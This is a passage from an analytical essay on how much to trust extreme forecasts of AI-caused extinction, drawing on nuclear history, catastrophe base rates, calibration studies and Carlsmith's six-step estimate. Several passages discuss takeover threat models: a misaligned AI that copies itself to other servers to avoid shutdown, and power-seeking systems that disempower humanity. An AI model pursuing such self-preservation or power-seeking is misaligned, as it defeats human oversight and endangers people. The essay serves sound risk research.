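The last major difference is that deterrence helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, whereas competition encourages the development of AI. A country that launched its missiles first could expect retaliation, and Gunitsky, a political scientist, explains that nuclear weapons made every country a hostage. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, has no cities or people to lose. Its owners can threaten to switch it off, but this deters it only if it expects them to do so and values its own survival. It might also have copies on other servers. Companies have a reason to release more powerful models before their rivals do, because they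 can expect to gain customers.

Building AI is in this respect more like building nuclear weapons than firing them, and Cold War pessimists were right that the superpowers would keep building. If today's pessimists are right, building and running a superintelligence would itself be fatal, so restraint would have to come much earlier than it did with nuclear weapons. Mueller also attributes the long peace to the memory of 1945 and satisfaction with its results, which made leaders unwilling to start a major war. That offers little reassurance about AI, because an AI catastrophe could happen without anybody wanting one. He now cites a *New York Times* editorial that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". Governments have done so before, but the quotation doesn't address whether they will decide in time.

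### Which past cases to count

Failed forecasts are only one possible reference class for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think no class is suitable, but the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has tried several. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), he collected wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters from Wikipedia lists. He found 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For disasters that kill at least 10%, he estimated 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. He then added 10 percentage points for AI, which he presented as a personal judgment. That addition is five times the 2% that the median LEAP expert gave for an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2050.

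Steinhardt extrapolated the 0.2% from smaller disasters, assuming that a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. The table in his draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, contains only two disasters that killed more than 10% of humanity: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Counting those two cases over about 2,000 years gives a rate of 0.1% a year, half his estimate. No disaster in the table came close to killing everyone, so this rate is for a much smaller event than extinction.

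New technologies appear safer. Steinhardt notes that none has caused a disaster that killed 1% of humanity within a decade. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases. The chance that the next major technology causes such a disaster is then 1.9% if we count 50 so far, or 0.1% if we count 1,000. History doesn't settle how finely to divide technology, or whether the safety of earlier inventions, such as better ploughs, is evidence about superintelligence.

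The economist Jeffrey Miron also uses this class in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, where he argues that people who predict catastrophe from new technologies overestimate the harm and underestimate how well society adapts. The 1960s panic about automation is a good example, but several of his other examples show the opposite mistake. In 1977 the computer executive Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to want a computer at home, and in 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of gaining a significant market share. Both men underestimated a new technology, as people who expect little from AI may be doing now.

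Species that met a more capable species are a much more alarming reference class. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly a third of the mammal species heavier than 10 kg died out. Steinhardt follows a scientific review that attributes most of this to humans, with a changing climate contributing. The losses were 5% in sub-Saharan Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans, but 66% in North America and 67% in Australasia. By comparison, a species normally has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given year.

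Most new predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator that kills too many of them starves. Humans were an exception because they were new to most of the animals they hunted and could eat something else when one species became scarce. Steinhardt thinks AI could also be an exception because it can copy itself and adapt quickly, humans have not evolved to resist it, and it might learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. But he also says that a species can't drive another to extinction if it depends on that species to reproduce, and AI still needs people to run power stations and chip factories. People also design AI and have a chance to switch it off, whereas the animals that humans hunted had no such control over humans.

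Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected estimates of the share of species that die out when a newly capable one appears. They range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, but their weighted geometric mean, which gives very high estimates less influence, is 0.524%. The choice of average therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 13, and applying either average to AI also requires deciding whether AI resembles a species.

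Gunitsky suggests another comparison, with governments that depend on armies strong enough to overthrow them. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command, which makes their armies worse at fighting. Similarly, AI developers can make a system safer by limiting what it can do. There are many past cases of armies obeying and of armies seizing power, but unlike extinction, a coup leaves a country that can try again.

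None of these comparisons gives a probability near 99%, so anyone that confident must rely on arguments specific to AI. The comparisons don't make a very low estimate easy to defend either. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the species comparison is the right one, and uses its average of 6.69%. Even if the risk is otherwise zero, they should start at about 0.67%, which is 67 times LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%. Arguments specific to AI could then justify a lower number.

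### How far trust should fall

Suppose an AI expert gives a 99% probability of extinction by some date. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasts like this are reliable, meaning that the predicted events happen as often as the forecasters say. If they aren't reliable, the observer would ignore the forecast and say 5%. The observer's own probability of extinction is therefore 52%, halfway between 99% and 5%.

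The observer then learns that a nuclear strategist with a similar argument was 99% sure of war, and that no war came. For simplicity, suppose that the fallback probability for nuclear war was also 5%. Peace then had a 1% chance if such forecasts are reliable and a 95% chance if they aren't. If the nuclear and AI forecasts are alike in every way that matters, the observer's trust in the AI expert should fall from 50% to about 1%. If the strategist and the AI expert had both said 10% instead, peace would have had a 90% chance if such forecasts are reliable and a 95% chance if they aren't, so trust would fall only to 48.6%.

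Since the cases differ in important ways, the observer might give only a 50% chance that the nuclear failure applies to AI. The observer's trust in predictions of AI extinction should then be halfway between its old value and the value it would have if the failure did apply.

| Chance that the nuclear record applies | Trust in the 99% forecast | Resulting probability of extinction | Trust in the 10% forecast | Resulting probability of extinction |
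|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 43% | 49.7% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 26% | 29% | 49.3% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 6% | 48.6% | 7.4% |

At a 50% chance, trust in the 99% forecast falls by almost half, while trust in the 10% forecast falls by less than one percentage point. Trust in a 50% forecast, which is close to Soares's estimate for the next decade, would fall to 42%.

Mueller dislikes this asymmetry. He calls AI alarmists "more cagey" than Morgenthau, and predicts that if humanity is still here in ten years they will claim to have been "90 percent right". They would not deserve much credit, since survival would slightly favour anyone who had given a lower probability of extinction. But someone who believes the probability is 10% is not being evasive by saying so.

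The long peace adds only a little credibility to reassuring forecasts about AI, just as it did to reassuring forecasts about nuclear war. Even if the two cases were exactly alike, the observer's trust in an AI expert who puts the risk at 0.1% would rise from 50% to only 51%.

A longer list of failed predictions would change these results less than one might expect. If the cases are alike, a second independent failed prediction made with 99% confidence reduces trust in the AI expert from about 1% to 0.01%. But if an observer gives only a 50% chance that past failures apply to AI, their trust will never fall below 25%, however many failures are on the list. To go lower, they need better reasons to think that the AI forecast shares the faults of the earlier ones.

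## How accurate are people when they say they are almost certain?

The same error could affect forecasts of nuclear war and of AI extinction if it comes from the forecasters rather than the subject. Overconfidence is the obvious candidate, and psychologists have measured it for half a century by asking people how sure they are of answers that researchers can check.

### Odds of a million to one

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a series of experiments on people who felt virtually certain, published in 1977 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In the first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

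Some people may say 100% loosely, so the researchers ran a second experiment using odds, which have no upper limit. For each pair of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, participants said which one kills more Americans and gave the odds that they were right.

| Stated odds of being right | Wrong answers the odds imply | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | about 25% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
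| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% or less | 10–15% |

Confidence roughly matched accuracy up to odds of about 3 to 1. Accuracy hardly improved between 3 to 1 and 100 to 1. At the highest odds, people made at least 1,000 times as many mistakes as their odds implied. Those answers were still more accurate than the ones given at 100 to 1, so the extreme odds were somewhat informative.

The participants might have misunderstood odds or not taken the task seriously. In one repeat of the experiment, the researchers therefore gave a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities, and people remained overconfident. In another, the researchers offered to play for money on every answer that a participant had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Thirteen of 19 people accepted, although 12% of those answers were wrong and the stated odds implied an error rate of no more than 2%.

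A more serious objection is that researchers who write quizzes tend to pick questions with surprising answers, which mislead people who reason sensibly from what they know. In *Probabilistic mental models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) instead drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which was larger, and average overconfidence disappeared. Difficulty also matters, because people are most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones.

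So how often people are wrong when they claim to be certain depends on the question. Most people are certain of thousands of ordinary facts and almost never wrong about them. But whether AI will cause human extinction is a hard question on which well-informed people disagree, so it is more like the questions in the researchers' quizzes than the random pairs of cities.

### Two decades of political forecasts

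Quiz participants are usually students, and experts might know their own limits better. Philip Tetlock tested this in a project on political and economic forecasting that ran for almost 20 years, and published the results in 2005. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. A score of 0 meant the outcome was impossible or nearly so, and 10 meant it was certain.

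Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (*The Atlantic*, 2019), 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* puts the second figure at about 27%.

Rounding may explain part of this error. An expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to choose between 0 and 1 on the scale, and would sensibly choose 0. But even if every 0 meant a 5% chance and every 10 meant 95%, no more than 5% of these forecasts should have been wrong. Events rated impossible happened three times as often as that, and events rated certain failed to happen more than five times as often.

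The review also repeats the best-known verdict on these experts, that they did little better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated his results, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says the project never showed experts to be as bad as that. The extreme forecasts support him. Someone who picked one of three outcomes at random and called it impossible would be wrong a third of the time, and someone who called it certain would be wrong two-thirds of the time. The experts were wrong 15% and 27% of the time, less than half as often, so they knew a good deal, though less than they thought.

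### A tournament with regular scores

Tetlock's experts had little incentive to be accurate and seldom received prompt feedback. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began a forecasting tournament that supplied both. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of forecasts from the winning team, which Tetlock helped to run. The data cover 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. Forecasters could revise their numbers at any time until a question closed. They saw their Brier scores regularly, and a leaderboard ranked them.

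On average, these forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about two percentage points (the paper's abstract says 3%), compared with an average of 12 for Tetlock's experts. An hour of training in probability roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, from 4.3 points to 2.0. Overconfidence was 0.7 points among people who had the training and shared their reasoning in online teams.

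People were much more overconfident at the top of the scale than on average. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with complete certainty came true even less often, 84% of the time. The certain forecasts were 7.8% of the total, so if every forecast counts equally, they contributed about 1.2 points (7.8% of 16 points), more than half of the overall overconfidence.

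The worst extreme forecasts came soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information. Moore and colleagues compare them to a batter swinging for a home run. Certainty was also risky because IARPA rejected questions whose outcome it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely. A forecaster who was certain on the first day was therefore disagreeing with IARPA's judgment that the outcome was hard to predict. Anyone who is certain about whether AI will cause human extinction similarly disagrees with the many informed people who consider the question open.

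Feedback probably helped these volunteers, as it does in other fields. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters all get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. But the tournament does not prove that feedback was the cause. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start and did not improve with up to three years of experience. They were also unusually well educated and, unlike pundits, had little to gain from bold statements. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably better calibrated on it.

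### Are very low probabilities too low or too high?

Findings on low probabilities appear to conflict. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, report that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. Yet events that Tetlock's experts called impossible happened 15% of the time, so the experts had underestimated their probability.

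Both can be true of the same forecasts. Suppose that 100 events each have a 2% chance of happening, and 100 others each have a 30% chance. A forecaster knows these two figures but puts a fifth of the events in the wrong group. The average forecast for the truly rare events is then

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%,

which is almost four times too high. Now take the 100 events to which the forecaster gave 2%. Eighty of them really are rare and 20 are not, so the share that happens is also

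0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%.

A forecaster can overestimate the probability of rare events, and yet the events they call rare can happen more often than they predict. Random mistakes alone can produce both results. When the true probability is near zero, a mistake can raise the forecast much more than it can lower it.

Someone who hears an expert put the risk of extinction at 0.1% knows the stated figure but not the true risk, so the second calculation applies. It is a reason to treat the risk as somewhat higher than 0.1%. The first calculation would apply if the listener had independent grounds for thinking extinction extremely unlikely. The listener could then reasonably suspect that a survey median of several per cent was too high.

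The direction of the error also differs by subject. Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of change were uncommon, occurring within 25 years in about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but, on average, underestimated changes to borders. Lowering all the forecasts on the assumption that people overestimate rare events would have made the border forecasts worse.

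### Percentages and "1 in X"

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute showed this in surveys connected with its 2022 tournament on extinction risks. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that humanity will die out by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%.

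In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people examples of other probabilities, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
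|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If their answers are taken literally, the people who had given humanity a one-in-twenty chance of extinction now thought extinction less likely than a given baby becoming president. AI's share of the total risk barely changed, at 40% in the percentage format and 50% in the other. They seem to have had an opinion about how AI compares with other dangers, but no settled opinion about the size of the risk.

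Neither format necessarily shows what respondents really believed. A percentage box encourages people to answer in whole numbers between 1 and 99. The follow-up changed both the format and the list of examples, and several of those examples were tiny probabilities that may have lowered the answers. A cleaner experiment would show people the same examples in both formats, or replace the lightning strike with more common misfortunes.

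It is also unclear how much the effect applies to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, expected it to be smaller for experts, because most already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. Even if experts moved only a third as far on a logarithmic scale, changing the format would turn a 5% estimate into about 0.06%.

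Coarse scales also distort small probabilities. The researchers had the forecasters of 1988 and 1997 answer in steps of ten percentage points and told them to write 0 for any probability closer to 0 than to 10%. A zero could therefore mean 4% or one in a million, and 65% of all the forecasters' answers were zeros.

People can do better with practice and a finer scale. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who studied whether rounding makes forecasts less accurate, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. A skilled forecaster's 2% can therefore mean something different from 5%. But this holds for questions that resolve quickly and in large numbers. It gives little reason to think a survey respondent can distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from a 1 in 10 million chance.

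### Why averages can be too cautious

People who claim near certainty usually give probabilities that are too extreme, but researchers often find that the average of many people's forecasts is not extreme enough. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock imagines several advisers who each tell a leader that something has a 70% probability, relying on different sources such as code-breaking. Most people sense that the leader should then be more than 70% sure.

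Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction in the simplest case. Suppose there are three advisers, each began at even odds, and their evidence is independent. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, and the combined odds are

(7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1,

or about 93%. If all three had read the same intercepted message, the answer would remain 70%. Tetlock recommends making the average more extreme in proportion to the diversity of the forecasters' viewpoints.

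Han and Budescu describe two further reasons why averages end up too close to 50%. Errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% can go mainly in one direction, so a few of them pull the average towards 50%. People who know they lack information also move their own forecasts towards 50%, even when the group as a whole has that information. Experts' combined forecasts need less correction than those of other groups, and a median needs less than a mean.

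A single forecaster who says 99% has usually overrated the evidence, so an observer should often adjust that estimate towards 50%. An average of 70% across several forecasters may be too close to 50%, because it may not reflect that they know different things, and an observer should often make it more extreme. But most experts on AI extinction have read the same arguments, and none has secret evidence of how a superintelligence behaves, so there is much less reason to adjust their average this way.

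### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, someone else can correct the numbers afterwards. This is called recalibration. A common method multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, written γ (gamma), which is the same as raising the odds to the power γ. For a stated probability p, the corrected probability is

p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The formula leaves probabilities unchanged when γ is 1, pulls them towards 50% when γ is below 1, and pushes them towards 0% or 100% when γ is above 1. Probabilities of exactly 0%, 50% and 100% never change, so the formula cannot correct a claim of complete certainty.

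In the tournament, forecasts made at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, came true 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. The value of γ that turns 19 into 9 is ln 9 / ln 19, or about 0.75. In the experiment on causes of death, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. This requires a γ of only 0.22, which is a much larger correction.

| Stated probability | Corrected with γ = 0.75 (tournament) | Corrected with γ = 0.22 (causes of death) |
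|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 99% | 97% | 73% |
| 1% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 12% |

The second value fits part of its own data surprisingly well. It predicts an accuracy of 88% at odds of 10,000 to 1, and participants were right 85% to 90% of the time at that level and above. But it would turn odds of 3 to 1 (75%), which were about right, into 56%, so one constant cannot describe even this group across the whole scale.

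For extinction, the adjusted probability depends largely on the choice of γ. The tournament's value barely changes Yampolskiy's 99.99% and raises LeCun's 0.01% only to 0.1%. The other value changes the two forecasts to 88% and 12%. Forecasters normally choose the γ that would have given the best scores on past questions. This requires known outcomes, which no extinction forecast has yet. When Han and Budescu recalibrated forecasts from a European Central Bank survey of economists, they had to leave out every forecast whose outcome was not yet known.

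Borrowing a γ from another subject is also risky. In the bank's survey, the median best γ was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for economic growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so even within one economy the typical correction went in different directions. For one inflation question, the best γ was 0.62 for one economist and 3.91 for another. A single outcome would not provide a reliable γ for extinction forecasts either. If someone said 99%, the best γ would be as large as possible if the event happened, because that pushes the forecast to 100%, and as small as possible if the deadline passed safely.

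### What carries over to a single catastrophe

The best-calibrated people in these studies answered many questions and soon learned the results. Nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting extinction. The questions also involved much less extreme probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Methods that work in that range may not work for probabilities around one in a thousand.

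Even a perfect record in these studies could not confirm an extreme probability. If a forecaster had been almost certain about all 344 tournament questions and right every time, their true error rate could still be 0.87%, since that rate would produce a perfect record one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 independent questions without a mistake, and the average volunteer answered 65. The studies can therefore show that people who say 99.9% or 0.1% are often wrong, but they cannot show that anyone should be believed when they give such extreme probabilities.

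In Tetlock's project, experts were most overconfident when they forecast distant events in their own fields, which is what experts on AI risk do. Their overconfidence on these questions exceeded 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for people making short-term forecasts outside their fields. This is the best empirical reason to discount an expert's near certainty about AI, whether of extinction or of safety, but it doesn't show which view is closer to the truth.

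Specialists sometimes forecast better than non-specialists over long periods. In the 1988 and 1997 forecasts, specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons in 66 cases and were wrong in 23% of them, while non-specialists were wrong in 45% of such forecasts. However, specialists did no better than non-specialists on border changes. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the groups were small, the questions easy and the period calm.

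In 1997, 34 forecasters also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat, the closest event in these studies to an unprecedented catastrophe. Specialists on nuclear proliferation gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, or a little under 0.5% a year, and the others gave it 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists have the better average Brier score over the two periods that have ended, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, their score would have been the worse of the two, 0.85 against 0.73.

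## How often is the argument behind an extreme number itself wrong?

Calibration studies measure forecasters' accuracy, but even a careful, well-calibrated person can be wrong about extinction if they trust a flawed argument. Argument error is the possibility that the model or reasoning behind a probability is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed in *Probing the Improbable* why it matters most for extreme probabilities.

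### Adding the chance of a flaw

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The people who wrote it cannot include the possibility that they made a mistake they didn't notice, so the reader has to add it:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

X is the catastrophe, and "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the first half is slightly less than one in a billion. The reader's probability should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

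The formula works the same way for very high probabilities. Suppose someone argues that extinction is 99% likely, and a listener thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the chance at 10%. The listener's probability should be

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10% = 72.3%.

These doubts lower the odds of extinction from 99 to 1 (99%) to about 2.6 to 1 (72%). They would have lowered an original claim of 20% only to 17%.

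A listener must be very confident in an argument to accept an extreme number from it. Even if a sound argument would make extinction certain, a listener who would put the risk at 10% if the argument were unsound could reach 99% only by being 98.9% sure that it is sound. To accept LeCun's 0.01%, a listener who would otherwise put the risk at 1% would have to be at least 99% sure that LeCun's reasoning is sound, even if sound reasoning would reduce the risk to zero.

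The hardest number to choose is the fallback, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A guess that sounds modest, such as 5%, can be far too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a major eruption in the next 50 years. The friend thinks 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, so he says 5%, which is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Comparisons with past cases are a better source for the fallback, although they give a wide range for AI.

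Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause one. They accept that very small probabilities can be reliable, citing Yudkowsky's remark that otherwise nobody could run a lottery. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

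### How often scientific work contains errors

Nobody has measured how often arguments about catastrophes are flawed, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other work, all from 2008 or earlier.

| Kind of work | Errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | journals retracted 0.006%, or an estimated 0.1–1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best |
| Drug doses in hospitals | about 1–2% wrong |
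| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% flawed |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | about 88% contained errors |

The rates differ because they measure different things. Most of the flawed statistics came from rounding and copying mistakes, many of which would not change a conclusion. Retractions, on the other hand, undercount serious errors, because a paper can be badly wrong without anyone withdrawing it. The figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw look optimistic for a long technical argument, but we can't tell from them whether the chance for an argument about AI is 1% or 50%.

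It helps to ask where an argument might fail. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954, leading American physicists who knew the stakes tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat, and the true age is over a hundred times greater.

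Researchers can check a calculation by repeating it, and a model by comparing it with rival models. Theory is much harder to check, and most of the doubt about AI concerns theory, because no established theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave.

### Official estimates that failed

The physicist Richard Feynman was on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

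NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also found a flaw in NASA's reasoning about the booster rockets' rubber seals, one of which later failed and destroyed *Challenger*. The designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, but when hot gas eroded one by a third of its radius on an earlier flight, NASA concluded that it had a safety factor of three. The erosion was a sign that NASA did not understand what was happening inside the joint, so it had no reason to expect the erosion to stop at a third next time.

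*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares *Challenger* with AI and considers the objection that the shuttle engineers had solid evidence for their probabilities, which AI forecasters lack. The paper's answer is that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the difference is one of degree. That is true, but the difference is large, because Feynman could cite nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which failed, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

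Nuclear engineers made more careful estimates than NASA's managers. In 1975 a study for the American nuclear regulator, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and multiplied the probabilities of the failures in each sequence. Reviewers later concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

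American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5%, compared with about 22% if the true rate was 1 in 2,000. The accident favoured the higher rate by about nine to one, which is substantial evidence against the study's number but much weaker than the evidence against NASA's. The study does deserve some credit for identifying small leaks and operator mistakes as major dangers, since both contributed to the accident.

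In 2011, a tsunami disabled several safeguards at once at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. If two backup generators each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But a wave that floods one generator will probably flood the other. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about six metres, less than half the height of the one that came. Its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had treated the result as hypothetical.

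These estimates show two ways a very low probability can be wrong. The estimator may have treated a warning sign as a safety margin, or multiplied the probabilities of failures that share a cause. Like the famous forecasts of nuclear war, these estimates are not a representative sample.

### Three arguments for one low number

Very low estimates are easier to believe when separate arguments support them. Particle physics has examples of both weak and strong support.

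Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. According to Ord and colleagues, the analysis took about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

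The safety analysis overlooked the survivorship effect, and the collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original, so the analysis was probably right in its conclusion despite the flaw.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument could justify that number, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is bound to be far larger. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸.

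The published safety analysis, which Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings, is much more convincing than his number. It has three layers:

- Several different physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have made similar ones that lodged in the Earth, evidently without harm.
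- If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

The collider can be dangerous only if all three arguments fail. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. The third argument also avoids the survivorship effect because it relies on distant stars.

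The three arguments are not fully independent, because the same physicists made them and they all rely on some of the same physics. If a shared assumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and all three arguments fail without it, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues praised the analysis but wanted more work, because nobody had justified a low figure for the risk if the analysis was wrong.

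Sceptics about AI extinction have no evidence as strong as the survival of ancient stars, though LeCun's claim that AI improves gradually and Klainerman's claim that new ideas must come from humans are separate arguments.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Many estimates of AI risk break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research or military strategy. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and all the steps must happen by 2070.

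| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some dangerous systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% |
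| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means that humanity permanently loses most of its potential, which could happen without extinction. Carlsmith's initial estimate is too high to count as an extreme probability, but people often reach much lower numbers by the same method. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

Modest changes to each step were enough to double the total. Raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points each and the last to 99% gives a product of 12.5%, while lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith found that his own low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Errors compound when people multiply several uncertain numbers. This may help explain why AI experts in a survey that titotal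 describes put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

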